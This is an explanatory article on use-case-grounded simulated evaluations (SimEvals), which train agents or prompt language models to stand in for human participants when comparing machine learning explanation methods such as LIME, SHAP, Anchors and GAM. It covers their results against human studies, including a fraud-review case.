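# SimEvals: testing machine learning explanations on simulated users before human studies

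## Why simulate users, and how a SimEval works

A SimEval, short for use-case-grounded simulated evaluation, tests explanations of a machine learning model before researchers show them to people. An explanation is any output meant to help a person understand why a model made its prediction, such as a list of the features (items of input data, like a person's age) that most influenced it. The researcher trains a second machine learning model, the agent, to answer the questions of a planned human study from the same material a participant would get. If the agent answers new questions well with a certain explanation and poorly without it, the explanation contains information relevant to the task. Chen, Johnson and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University presented the method in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

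### Proxy metrics and human studies

Deep neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees make predictions through computations too long for anyone to follow. Researchers in interpretable machine learning, also known as explainable AI, have proposed many methods for explaining these models. They usually first evaluate a method with proxy metrics, which score a technical property such as faithfulness (whether the explanation matches what the model does) or stability (whether repeated runs give the same explanation). Proxy metrics are easy to compute and reproduce, but they don't involve the task an explanation is meant to help with. *Simulated User Studies for Explanation Evaluation*, a 2021 workshop paper by Chen, Plumb and colleagues, gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether an explanation helps engineers notice a fault in a model's training data, such as a column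 whose missing values were filled in badly. No known proxy metric measures whether an explanation helps with this task.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted evaluations by how close they come to real use. Application-grounded evaluation has real users do their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often lay people, a simplified task. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a proxy metric instead of people. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered human evaluation essential but acknowledged that even a simple experiment requires time, money and ethical approval, which may be more than a machine learning researcher can manage.

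Few researchers test their explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those, 0.7% of all the papers, reported a human study. That share is probably too low, since the search would miss any paper whose abstract doesn't mention its participants. An earlier survey that Suh and colleagues cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, found that one in five evaluated with users. According to Chen and colleagues, most of the studies that do take place compare only a few explanation methods at their default settings, and researchers often pick those methods because they are well known.

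### The use-case-grounded workflow

Ameet Talwalkar, the senior author of the SimEvals paper, is an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon and chief scientist at the software company Datadog. He has argued for years that researchers should tie evaluation to concrete tasks, including in a talk for Columbia University's *Foundations Seminar* (2025). *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, compares explanations to medical instruments. An X-ray helps a doctor find a fracture and a heart-rate monitor helps find an irregular rhythm, but neither gives a general understanding of the patient's health. On this view, an explanation needs a purpose specific enough to test, such as finding out whether an image model recognises tennis rackets by the people who hold them, rather than a vague one such as "debugging".

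Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, set out the resulting workflow in three steps:

1. Define a concrete use case, if necessary with experts in the field concerned.
2. Select the explanation methods to compare, along with baselines that contain no explanation.
3. Evaluate the methods against the baselines, ultimately in a study with real users.

The baselines matter because an explanation can look useful even when the model's prediction alone would have worked as well. Chen and Talwalkar describe four stages of evaluation, from cheap tests that give a weak signal to expensive studies of the actual task. They adapted the scheme from Doshi-Velez and Kim, adding SimEvals as a separate stage between proxy metrics and studies with people. Like a proxy metric, a SimEval needs no participants, but it has a task with right and wrong answers, as a human study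 does.

SimEvals grew out of an earlier proposal by Chen, Li and colleagues for a "simulation evaluation", in which an expert writes a scoring rule by hand. In the tennis example, the rule would measure how much weight an explanation puts on the person in the picture. Chen, Plumb and colleagues replaced the rule with a trained agent. Their workshop paper described two phases, "domain acquisition" (training) and "knowledge evaluation" (testing). It compared the agents with two published human studies but did not run a new one. The 2022 paper added a third use case and experiments with participants.

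The workshop paper's results are also a good reason not to choose explanations by reputation. The researchers flipped 1% of the labels in four datasets and trained agents to detect the fault from five data points at a time. With explanations from SHAP, a popular method, agents were right 71.6% of the time on bank marketing data and 99.5% on room occupancy data. GAM, another method, did slightly better than SHAP on census records (85.8% against 81.2%) but much worse on online shopping data (68.3% against 93.3%). These scores come from agents, not people, but they suggest that a method's success on one dataset is a poor guide to its success on another.

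### Four explanation methods

The SimEvals experiments use four methods, LIME, SHAP, Anchors and GAM, and much of what follows depends on how their outputs differ.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of one input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The fit minimises the sum of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² over the altered copies z, where f is the model being explained, g is the linear model, and π(z) is larger the closer z is to the original input. The user gets the weights of g, one per feature. In an example from the paper, sneezing and headache count towards a prediction of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

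SHAP also returns one number per feature, so it can look just like LIME on a screen. But SHAP takes the difference between the model's prediction for this input and its prediction for a baseline input, and divides that difference among the features using rules from game theory. A SHAP score is therefore a share of that difference, whereas a LIME weight is closer to a slope, an estimate of how the output would change near this input. Chen, Li and colleagues warn against using SHAP scores as slopes, because the method doesn't guarantee that they will work that way.

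Anchors produces a set of conditions, such as a particular occupation and an age between two bounds, under which the model's prediction nearly always stays the same. A generalised additive model (GAM) is itself a prediction model. It adds up a separate curve for each feature, and the explanation consists of each feature's contribution to the total. Comparisons with GAM are therefore slightly confounded, because the prediction models differ as well as the explanations. Chen and colleagues would have preferred to use a single model throughout, but the SHAP software could not handle the GAM implementation they used.

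### Building and testing an agent

To run a SimEval, a researcher needs three things: a base dataset D of inputs x and their true outcomes y, a base model family (a type of prediction model), and a function that gives the use case label, which is the correct answer to each study question. The researcher trains a model f from this family on D, and f is the base model that the explanations should explain. All agents share these three things but differ in their information content, which is everything a participant would see for one question (data, prediction and explanation). The researcher trains one agent for each candidate explanation and compares their accuracies.

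In forward simulation, the simplest use case, participants see an input and predict what the base model will output for it. Chen and colleagues took their version from a human study by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal. The dataset D contains records from the 1994 US census, and the base model f is a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000.

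*Data generation.* The researcher splits D into portions and trains the base model f on one of them. For each sampled record x, an explanation method E produces the explanation E(x, f). The agent observes the pair (x, E(x, f)), and the use case label is f(x). The label stays f(x) even when the base model is wrong about someone's income, because the task is to predict the model's output. When x consists of d numbers, LIME or SHAP adds another d, so the agent reads 2d numbers. For the no-explanation baseline, the researcher builds the same dataset with x alone as the observation.

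*Agent training.* The agent learns to predict f(x) from the observations by ordinary supervised learning. This corresponds to the practice round of a human study, in which participants answer questions and find out whether they were right. The researcher does not need to know beforehand how to use the explanation, because the agent learns a strategy from the labelled examples.

*Agent evaluation.* The researcher then measures the agent's accuracy on observations not used in training. Chen and colleagues use this accuracy as their measure of predictive information. They trained on up to 1,000 observations and tested on 250, which for tabular data generally requires no specialised hardware. An agent can already score well without an explanation, because a census record alone contains a good deal of information about what the model will predict. The researcher is therefore interested in how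 much accuracy rises when the agent receives E(x, f) as well as x.

Forward simulation is a local problem because the answer depends on the individual input. In a global problem, the answer is a property of the whole base model, such as whether its training data contained a systematic error. A single base model therefore provides only one answer, and an agent cannot learn from examples that all have the same label. For their "data bugs" use case, Chen and colleagues therefore drew a new subsample of the data for every observation, corrupted it with probability one half, and trained a new base model on it.

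Some local problems also need many base models, for a different reason. In the counterfactual reasoning use case, the participant decides whether the model's output would increase if a particular feature increased. If there were only one base model, and its output rose until that feature reached 12 and then fell, an agent could memorise the number 12 and answer every question without using the explanation. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial functions, each with its own turning point, and trained a separate base model on data from each.

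| Use case | One observation | Baseline | Use case label | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | x, E(x, f) | x | f(x) | One |
| Counterfactual reasoning | x, f(x), E(x, f) | x, f(x) | Does f(x) rise if a given feature rises? | New one per observation |
| Data bugs | A set of up to 1,000 triples x, f(x), E(x, f) | The same set without E(x, f) | Did the training data contain the error? | New one per observation |

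The sets in the last row require an agent that can take in many explanations at once and ignore their order. One explanation rarely reveals a fault in the training data, but a pattern across hundreds of them may. Chen and colleagues use an architecture called Deep Sets, which processes every item with the same network φ, adds up the results, and passes the sum to a second network ρ. For a set of three items a, b and c, the output is ρ(φ(a) + φ(b) + φ(c)), which is the same whatever order the items are in. With a single item, as in the two local use cases, Deep Sets amounts to a standard neural network.

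The choice of agent can greatly affect accuracy. When the researchers concatenated the items instead of summing them, accuracy with sets of 100 SHAP explanations dropped from 99.8% to 57.9%, and it took 4.5 times as much training data to recover. A low score can therefore mean that the agent was a poor fit or had too few examples, so it is worth trying another agent or more data before discarding an explanation.

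### Earlier simulations, and what the authors claim

Researchers had simulated users before 2022. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simulated and human subjects, and Chen and colleagues list several other precedents. Most of these simulated users followed hand-written rules. In the evaluation of Expo, a training technique that makes models easier to explain, the simulated user tries to push a prediction to a target value by repeatedly changing the feature with the largest weight. The score is the number of changes it takes. In their work on influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang simulated a user who checks the most influential examples for wrong labels. Such rules work when the researcher already knows how a person should use the explanation, and each rule applies to only one task.

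Danish Pruthi and colleagues came closer to SimEvals. They trained a student model to imitate a teacher model and measured how much explanations during training improved the student's performance. But they did not set out to reproduce the conditions of a human study, and their simulated results differed significantly from those of their own participants. Chen and colleagues' central requirement is that the agent should receive the same information a participant in the human study would see. Their method does not account for layout, wording or the cognitive biases that affect how people reason.

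SimEvals are "intended to inform, not replace" studies with people. Chen, Plumb and colleagues reason that an explanation must contain information about the answer before it can help anyone find it. A SimEval tests whether the explanation contains that information, so it is better suited to ruling out explanations than to confirming that they help people. An explanation that scores highly goes on to the human study, where participants may still fail to use it.

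An agent's accuracy does not predict human accuracy; in the SimEvals paper's own comparisons, people scored well below the agents. The paper recommends looking only at statistically significant differences between agents, because smaller ones may not carry over to people. If one explanation takes the agent to 95% and another leaves it near the baseline, the first is the better candidate for a human study. If the agents reach 57% and 60%, with overlapping margins of error, the SimEval gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

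## Three comparisons with human participants

For two of their use cases, counterfactual reasoning and data bugs, Chen and colleagues ran their own human studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For forward simulation, they reused the human results that Hase and Bansal (2020) reported in *Evaluating Explainable AI*.

The researchers randomly assigned the 80 participants in each Mechanical Turk study to four groups of 20. Three groups each saw explanations from a different method, and the fourth, the baseline, saw none. Participants answered 15 practice questions, with feedback after every five, and then 15 test questions without feedback. The questions came from the agents' data. Participants lived in the United States or Canada and earned $2.50 for a task that took 21 minutes on average.

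| Use case | Information content | Agent accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% ± 8.8 |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% ± 8.5 |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% ± 6.9 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |
| Data bugs | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
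| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| | Prediction only | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

The agents in the first two use cases trained on 1,000 examples. In the data bugs use case, every question contained 1,000 data points. The margins are 95% confidence intervals, but the margin for people shown LIME or Anchors in forward simulation applies to their gain over the baseline.

### Forward simulation

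Agents and people did best with LIME, less well with Anchors and worst without an explanation. Among people, only LIME's effect was statistically significant (a gain of 11.3 percentage points, p = 0.014). The agent gained 5 points with Anchors, but people's gain of 5.0 points could easily be chance (p = 0.234), so the results don't clearly show that Anchors helps people.

Hase and Bansal compared five explanation methods on census records and film reviews by testing 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Each combination of method and dataset had only a few students. In their forward test, students studied 16 examples of the model's behaviour and predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again.

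The students therefore never saw explanations of the inputs they were tested on. Hase and Bansal withheld these explanations on purpose, because a LIME explanation includes an estimate of the model's output and so nearly reveals the answer. The agent did receive the explanation of the record it was tested on, and with LIME that included LIME's own prediction. When Chen and colleagues removed everything except the feature weights, the agent's accuracy fell from 100% to 96.3%, still well above the baseline. Even then, the agent could use the explanation directly, while the students had to remember what they had learned from earlier ones, which some of them found hard. The comparison does not meet the paper's own requirement that agents and people receive the same information.

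The human figures also combine the forward test with a second test, in which students saw the model's output for one record and predicted its output for an edited copy. Hase and Bansal also reported the two tests separately, pooling census records and film reviews. In the forward test, LIME's gain of 5.7 points was not significant (p = 0.197). Hase and Bansal's base model was a small neural network, whereas the SimEval used a random forest.

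Chen and colleagues left out Hase and Bansal's other three methods on the grounds that none had outperformed the standard ones. On census data, those methods had raised human accuracy by 5.3, 1.7 and 0.3 points. Running agents on them would have been an easy extra test, since the human results already existed and at least two of the methods had barely improved people's accuracy. Without this test, forward simulation adds little evidence that agents can predict which explanations help.

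### Counterfactual reasoning

The second use case asks whether a model's prediction would rise if one feature rose. It comes from Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), who argued in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that SHAP-style scores are a poor guide to action. Their example is the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. The model predicts 2 for a person with x = 1 and 0 on average, so the Shapley value of x is 2. That large positive value might encourage the person to increase x further, but the function peaks at x = 1, so any change would lower the prediction.

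Kumar and colleagues did not test this on people, so Chen and colleagues designed a study of their own. They showed participants the height, length and price of a piece of furniture and asked whether the price would rise if the length increased. Participants with an explanation also saw an "importance score" for each measurement. The prices came from artificial functions of the form

y = 30 ± [(x₁ − a)² − (x₂ − b)²]

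where x₁ is the height and x₂ the length. For each function, the researchers drew a and b at random between 10 and 15, chose the sign by a virtual coin toss, and trained a new base model on 5,000 points.

A worked example shows why the price alone is not enough. Take an item with x₁ = 13 and x₂ = 12:

- With the plus sign, a = 12 and b = 14, the price is 30 + (1² − 2²) = 27. A small increase in x₂ brings it closer to b, so the price rises.
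- With the minus sign, a = 11 and b = 13, the price is 30 − (2² − 1²) = 27. A small increase in x₂ again brings it closer to b, but now the price falls.

Anyone who sees only the measurements and the price has the same information in both cases. A simplified derivation, which is not from the paper, shows what the explanations add. It assumes that the base model has learned the function exactly, that the two features are independent, and that LIME's weight equals the local slope. The slope with respect to x₂ is −2(x₂ − b) with the plus sign and +2(x₂ − b) with the minus sign, which gives +4 for the first function and −2 for the second. The sign of LIME's weight is therefore enough to answer the question.

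SHAP works differently. The function is additive, meaning that it is a sum of one term for each feature, so SHAP's value for x₂ is the x₂ term minus that term's average over the training data. Here x₂ is spread evenly from b − 5 to b + 5, and the average of (x₂ − b)² is 25/3, or about 8.3. With the plus sign, SHAP's value is therefore

8.3 − (x₂ − b)²

With x₂ = 12, this comes to 4.3 whether b is 14 or 10, because 12 is two units away from either number. If a = 12 in both cases, the price is 27 and the SHAP value for x₁ is the same too. Yet an increase in x₂ raises the price when b = 14 and lowers it when b = 10. SHAP can't distinguish the two cases because it gives the distance of x₂ from the turning point but not which side x₂ is on.

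This also explains the agent's modest score. Sometimes the distance does determine b: if x₂ is 13.5 and the distance is 2, b must be 11.5, since 15.5 is outside the permitted range. Chen and colleagues drew the test values of x₂ evenly between 11.25 and 13.75, so a quarter of the questions can be answered this way. An agent that got all of those right and guessed the rest would score 62.5%, the highest accuracy possible under these assumptions. The actual agent scored 64.9% ± 3.1.

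GAM has the same limitation. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) proved in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that SHAP values for an additive function recover the separate terms that a GAM would display. They also noted that these values are unrelated to the function's slope.

The problem extends beyond toy functions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that, like SHAP, divide the difference between a prediction and an average among the features. They proved that, for model classes as flexible as neural networks, no rule based on such scores can guarantee better results than random guessing about whether a prediction rises or falls. The theorem concerns the worst case, but SHAP also performed close to guessing in their experiments with neural networks on real data. LIME could do better than guessing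 on simple tabular data, but not on images, so its success with furniture prices may not carry over to other kinds of data.

Given this background, the agents' ranking is unsurprising, and Chen and colleagues had expected LIME to do better than SHAP. The human result was less predictable. Participants with LIME did significantly better than each of the other groups (p < 0.01 in every comparison), and the other groups did not differ significantly from one another. The exact p-values in the appendix don't follow the order of the group averages. They would if the labels for SHAP and GAM had been swapped, but such a swap would not affect LIME's lead.

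Individual results varied more with LIME than in the other groups, with a standard deviation of 28 points compared with 13 to 16. Chen and colleagues think that many participants, but not all, worked out how to use LIME's scores. The SHAP group's confidence interval lies entirely below 50%, which guessing would rarely produce, so some participants probably followed a rule that happened to be wrong for their questions.

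The wording of the instructions affected how participants answered. In a pilot study, the researchers explained that a positive importance score meant the measurement contributed to a high price. Several participants turned this into a strategy, answering that the price would rise whenever the length had a positive score. The final study used a vaguer definition so that people would learn from the feedback instead. But if LIME's weight is a slope, the pilot participants' strategy is correct for LIME, and the fuller definition might have widened its lead. The size of LIME's lead among humans therefore depends partly on the wording of the instructions, which the agents' scores don't reflect.

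The choice of agent also affected the results. The standard agent, a neural network, reached 92.9% accuracy with LIME after only four training examples. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with LightGBM, a method based on decision trees. With 4 or 16 examples, LightGBM scored 48% in every condition, which suggests that it had learned nothing. LIME's lead appeared only at 64 examples, where accuracy reached 99.6%. Human participants had 15 practice questions. With about that many examples, the neural network scored much higher with LIME than with no explanation, while LightGBM scored the same with either.

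### Data bugs

The third use case comes from *Interpreting Interpretability*, in which Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Six used GAM and five used SHAP to explore a model that predicted income from census data. The researchers had planted several faults in the data. In one, they changed the age to 38, the average in the dataset, for 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000. Missing values are often filled in with the average, but here the change created a false association between being 38 and having a high income, which appeared as a spike in the plots.

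Only four of the 11 data scientists expressed suspicion about age. One noticed the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Kaur and colleagues did not break this count down by tool. In a separate survey of 197 data scientists, participants read GAM's plots more accurately than SHAP's and found them less mentally demanding. But every participant in both studies had an explanation, so neither measures how much the tools helped.

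Chen and colleagues turned the data scientists' open-ended exploration into a yes-or-no question. Their participants looked at plots from a series of income prediction systems and decided whether each system had a "bug", learning from feedback. This task is much easier than the original, in which participants had no practice round to teach them what a fault looked like, but it lets researchers compare explanations with each other and with a baseline.

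The SimEval also helped set the number of data points in each question. With one point, agents scored only 63.2% with SHAP and 64.8% with GAM. With 10 points they scored 84.0% and 87.7%, and with 100 points both were almost perfect. Chen and colleagues settled on 1,000 points for the human study. Nobody could read 1,000 separate explanations, so they followed Kaur and colleagues and drew a scatter plot for each feature, with the feature's value on one axis and its importance score on the other. Using the SimEval to choose the number of points was sensible, because a study with one point per question would probably have failed whatever the explanation. But Chen and colleagues did not test people with fewer points, so the effect of this choice on human accuracy is unknown.

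Both agents and people did best with SHAP and GAM, and for people, each was significantly better than the other two conditions. LIME, the best method for furniture prices, was the weakest of the three explanations here, probably because it fits a straight line around each record and a narrow spike at one age hardly changes its slope. SHAP and GAM show how much each age contributes to the prediction, so the spike stands out. This reversal is the best evidence in the paper for evaluating explanations by use case, because a single ranking of the three methods would have been wrong for one of the two tasks, for people as well as agents.

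The agents' perfect scores depend on how much of the data is corrupted. Chen and colleagues found that a 30% corruption rate matched the plots published by Kaur and colleagues better than the stated 10%, and their main results appear to use 30%. At 10%, agents scored 82.3% ± 28.0 with SHAP and 75.2% ± 21.6 with GAM. These are averages of three runs, and the wide spread suggests that some agents nearly solved the task while others did little better than guessing. A researcher who ran the SimEval once at 10% could have rejected either method by bad luck. At 5%, agents scored 81.3% ± 3.6 with SHAP but only 58.7% ± 0.8 with GAM. Chen and colleagues also tried LightGBM on this use case and report only that its accuracy was low.

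An image experiment in the paper's appendix produced a negative result. Chen and colleagues took a task from a study by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, in which people looked for faults in a model that classified dogs by breed. The explanations were saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a prediction. To simulate one of the faults, Chen and colleagues scrambled the breed labels in the training data. Agents given the image and the model's prediction detected the fault with over 95% accuracy, while agents given the image and a saliency map scored between 50% and 65%. This agrees with the human study, where participants relied on the predictions to spot wrong labels. But no agents received both the prediction and a saliency map, so the experiment doesn't measure whether adding a map to the prediction helps.

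### Testing the rejected explanations

A method for screening explanations can let through ones that don't help people or reject ones that do. Researchers can discover the second kind of mistake only if they also test the rejected explanations on people, as Chen and colleagues did in both Mechanical Turk studies. LIME had a high agent score for counterfactual reasoning, as did SHAP and GAM for data bugs, and in all three cases people did significantly better than the baseline. Agent scores were low for SHAP and GAM in the first task and LIME in the second, and people showed no significant benefit from any of them.

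The six correct verdicts count as fewer than six independent results, because SHAP and GAM gave people similar information in both studies and were likely to succeed or fail together. With 20 people per condition, the studies could also have missed modest benefits. In the data bugs study, participants with LIME scored 7.3 points higher than those who saw only predictions. A rough calculation from the published margins gives a range of zero to 15 points for the true difference, so LIME may have helped a little.

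The tasks were also simple. The furniture items had only two measurements because pilot participants had struggled with three or more features, while real models often have dozens. Some comparisons were also less independent of earlier findings than others. The workshop paper by Chen and colleagues had already covered forward simulation and data bugs, and only counterfactual reasoning had no earlier human study to match.

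Most of the differences between agents were also very large. LIME led by about 35 points in counterfactual reasoning, and SHAP and GAM led by 24 in data bugs. Only Anchors, the favoured explanation in forward simulation, had a small lead, and the human evidence there is inconclusive. A task in the appendix is a promising candidate for a harder test. Kaur and colleagues had planted a second fault, in which two features carry the same information, and three of their 11 data scientists noticed it. When Chen and colleagues simulated the strongest version of this fault, agents scored 99.7% with SHAP but only 71.9% ± 24.7 with GAM. A human study of this task would show whether people also do better with SHAP than with GAM. Chen and colleagues did not run one, and in both of their Mechanical Turk studies agents scored almost the same with SHAP and GAM.

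## Later tests against existing human studies

### Fraud detection

The 2022 comparisons used simple tasks, with students or online workers as participants. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried SimEvals on a professional task, reviewing suspicious online purchases at Feedzai, a fraud detection company. They compared their agents with three fraud analysts from an earlier study by Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning Methods*. Valerie Chen belonged to both teams.

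In this setting, a fraud model scores every purchase. The merchant automatically accepts those with low scores and declines those with high ones, and analysts review the rest, about 15% of which are fraudulent. The analysts in the study reviewed 500 transactions in each of seven conditions. They saw the transaction data alone, the data with the model's score, or the data and score with one of five explanations. Three explanations came from LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for tree-based models) and TreeInterpreter, which also gives each feature a share of the prediction. The other two were controls that listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

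Accuracy is a poor measure for this task, because a missed fraud costs the merchant more than a blocked customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead used percent dollar regret: the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would bring. Lower is better. They assumed that an approved fraud costs three times the value of the purchase and a declined legitimate purchase costs 0.8 times its value. A legitimate purchase that goes through is worth four times its value, because the customer may return. This gives

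regret = (3 × approved frauds + 0.8 × declined legitimate purchases) / (4 × all legitimate purchases)

with each group measured in dollars. Suppose that 100 purchases of equal value include 15 frauds, and an analyst approves 8 of the frauds and declines 10 of the 85 legitimate purchases. The regret is (24 + 8) / 340, or 0.094, which is close to what the real analysts scored.

None of the explanations significantly changed the analysts' regret. The analysts did about as well with random features (0.090) and irrelevant ones (0.097) as with real explanations. The model's score cut the average review time from 79 to 51 seconds, but real explanations raised it to between 58 and 67 seconds. The analysts nevertheless felt more confident with LIME, when they were sure of 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% with the score alone. An earlier study by Sérgio Jesus and colleagues, with the same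 analysts, had found that explanations improved accuracy, but it had artificially raised the share of frauds to half and counted all mistakes equally.

Martin and colleagues trained one agent per condition on 1,000 transactions and validated it on 500. For each explanation, the 500 were those the analysts had seen with that explanation. Each agent received a transaction's 112 features, the model's score and, except in the baseline, an explanation listing the six most influential features. It learned to predict whether the transaction was fraudulent. Martin and colleagues chose a random forest after trying 12 configurations. The table gives the regret in each condition, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

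| Information content | Agents | Analysts | Fraud model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | 0.071 (0.054–0.087) | 0.100 (0.081–0.119) | 0.102 |
| LIME | 0.103 (0.061–0.131) | 0.116 (0.087–0.145) | 0.164 |
| TreeSHAP | 0.081 (0.052–0.105) | 0.097 (0.078–0.116) | 0.109 |
| Model score only | 0.097 (0.047–0.127) | 0.092 (0.068–0.112) | 0.133 |

Neither agents nor analysts did significantly better with an explanation, and Martin and colleagues count this as agreement. But with intervals this wide, two null results are weak support. The TreeInterpreter agent had 27% less regret than the baseline agent, and even that difference could be chance. A SimEval with so little statistical power would match almost any negative result from a human study. On average, agents did better with TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP than with the score alone, while analysts did slightly worse. Because no explanation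 helped the analysts, the comparison could not test whether a SimEval can identify a helpful explanation.

Martin and colleagues also note that regret was highest with LIME for both agents and analysts, though not significantly. But the transactions differed between conditions, and the fraud model also did worst on those in the LIME condition. Compared with the fraud model on the same transactions, the LIME agent reduced regret the most, by 37%, followed by TreeInterpreter at 30%, the score alone at 27% and TreeSHAP at 26%.

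An agent that receives the model's score could ignore everything else and flag all transactions above some cut-off. To check for this, Martin and colleagues compared the agents with the fraud model and found that the agents had lower regret in every condition. This suggests that the agents did more than copy the score, although a better cut-off could also have lowered their regret. The result doesn't show that the agents used the explanations, because the baseline agent had none and improved by a similar amount.

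The agents were no better than the fraud model at predicting which transactions an analyst would decline. Martin and colleagues measured this by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a transaction the analyst declined has a higher predicted risk than one the analyst did not. The agents scored between 0.68 and 0.73 and the fraud model between 0.70 and 0.73, where guessing gives 0.5. This is unsurprising, since the agents had learned to recognise fraud, not to imitate analysts. The analysts also had experience that isn't in the data, and less time to examine 112 features.

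When the agents and the analysts disagreed, the agents' decisions were often better. In the TreeInterpreter condition, the analysts approved 53 transactions that the agent flagged, and 40% of these were fraudulent. They declined 45 that the agent classified as legitimate, and only 11% of these were fraudulent. If the purchases were of similar value, following the agent would have cost the merchant less in both groups.

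Martin and colleagues also used the agents to explore a display that nobody had tested on people, which omitted the transaction data and showed only the score and the six-feature explanation. Regret hardly changed with TreeInterpreter (0.072) and rose somewhat with TreeSHAP (0.097). With LIME it rose significantly, to 0.152, perhaps because LIME's explanations used only 31 of the 112 features across all transactions. The TreeInterpreter result suggests that analysts might work faster from a short summary, but interviews with analysts gave this idea mixed support. When a transaction was legitimate, they considered all its features about equally important.

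Chen and Talwalkar concluded in 2023 that the Feedzai results supported both the user study's negative findings and the use of SimEvals as a first screen. The agents' scores would have given researchers little reason to choose these three explanations, and a team that had seen the scores might have looked for others before taking up the analysts' time. No one has tested whether a SimEval would have identified a better explanation in this setting.

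### Language models as participants

Other researchers have replaced participants with large language model (LLM) simulators, which are pretrained models prompted to answer as a participant would. This work grew less out of SimEvals than out of research on simulatability, the degree to which an explanation helps someone predict a model's outputs.

An LLM needs only a prompt, perhaps with a few examples, whereas a SimEval agent has to learn the task from labelled examples. This is because the LLM has already learned a great deal about loans, films and medicine from its training text. It can also rate how helpful an explanation seems, which a SimEval agent cannot do. But an LLM may have learned enough to answer without the explanation, and its training text may include the study that researchers want to reproduce.

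In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues were the first to replicate a user study on explanations with LLMs. In the original study, by Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne, an app judged whether a person was over the alcohol limit for driving or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. Participants saw either causal explanations, which gave the reason for the app's output, or counterfactual explanations, which described what would have changed it. They rated the explanations, predicted the app's output for new cases and stated their confidence.

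The best two of seven LLMs, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, reproduced six of the study's nine statistical outcomes. The LLMs did best on the prediction task and worst on confidence. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is narrow, because it comes from a single study of two similar kinds of explanation, and that the original results may have been in the models' training data.

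A small experiment gave a less encouraging result. In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 38 people tried to tell two species of iris apart using LIME explanations, similar examples from the training data, or no explanation. Both kinds of explanation significantly improved their accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy, measured on 38 sets of answers, did not differ significantly between conditions. The prompt included the average measurements of each species, so GPT-4o could probably classify the flowers without help. Its ratings of the explanations still differed clearly, so an LLM can rate an explanation as useful without becoming more accurate.

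### Rankings from 14 models

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) ran the largest comparison so far, *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, which covers 14 LLMs and adaptations of five human studies. They prompted each model repeatedly and ranked the explanations by the model's average results. They compared most of these rankings with the human ones using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.

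| Task | What the LLMs compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Five explanations of a film recommendation, and none | 0.76 |
| Teaching | Counterfactual, causal or no explanations of a hidden rule | 0.71 |
| Reliance | AI advice with similar cases, AI advice with feature scores, or no advice | 0.67 |
| Model improvement | Three dashboards for editing a diabetes model's training data | 0.57 |
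| Recourse | 200 plans for reversing a loan rejection | 0.51 |

The rank correlation averaged 0.65 overall, with individual models ranging from 0.31 (Gemma 3 27B) to 0.88 (GPT-5 mini). But rank correlation is a coarse measure when there are few conditions to rank. Three of the tasks had only three conditions, so without ties the correlation could only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. A value of 0.5 means that two neighbouring conditions are swapped. A random order gives a positive correlation half the time and a perfect one a sixth of the time.

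Kenny and colleagues also treat the ranking of conditions in the human studies as fixed, even where the differences between conditions are small. In the teaching study, people scored 63.6% with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% with none. If an LLM ranks two of these conditions in the opposite order, the disagreement may only reflect chance variation in the human scores.

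The recourse figure instead measures whether an LLM is less willing to carry out plans that require larger changes. A stronger relationship raises the score, even though the relationship was only moderate among people. Kenny and colleagues also left two results out of the main analysis after seeing them: a second measure of plan size, and a reliance task in which the LLMs did so well without advice that explanations could do little to improve their performance. The average of 0.65 is therefore only a rough indication of agreement with people.

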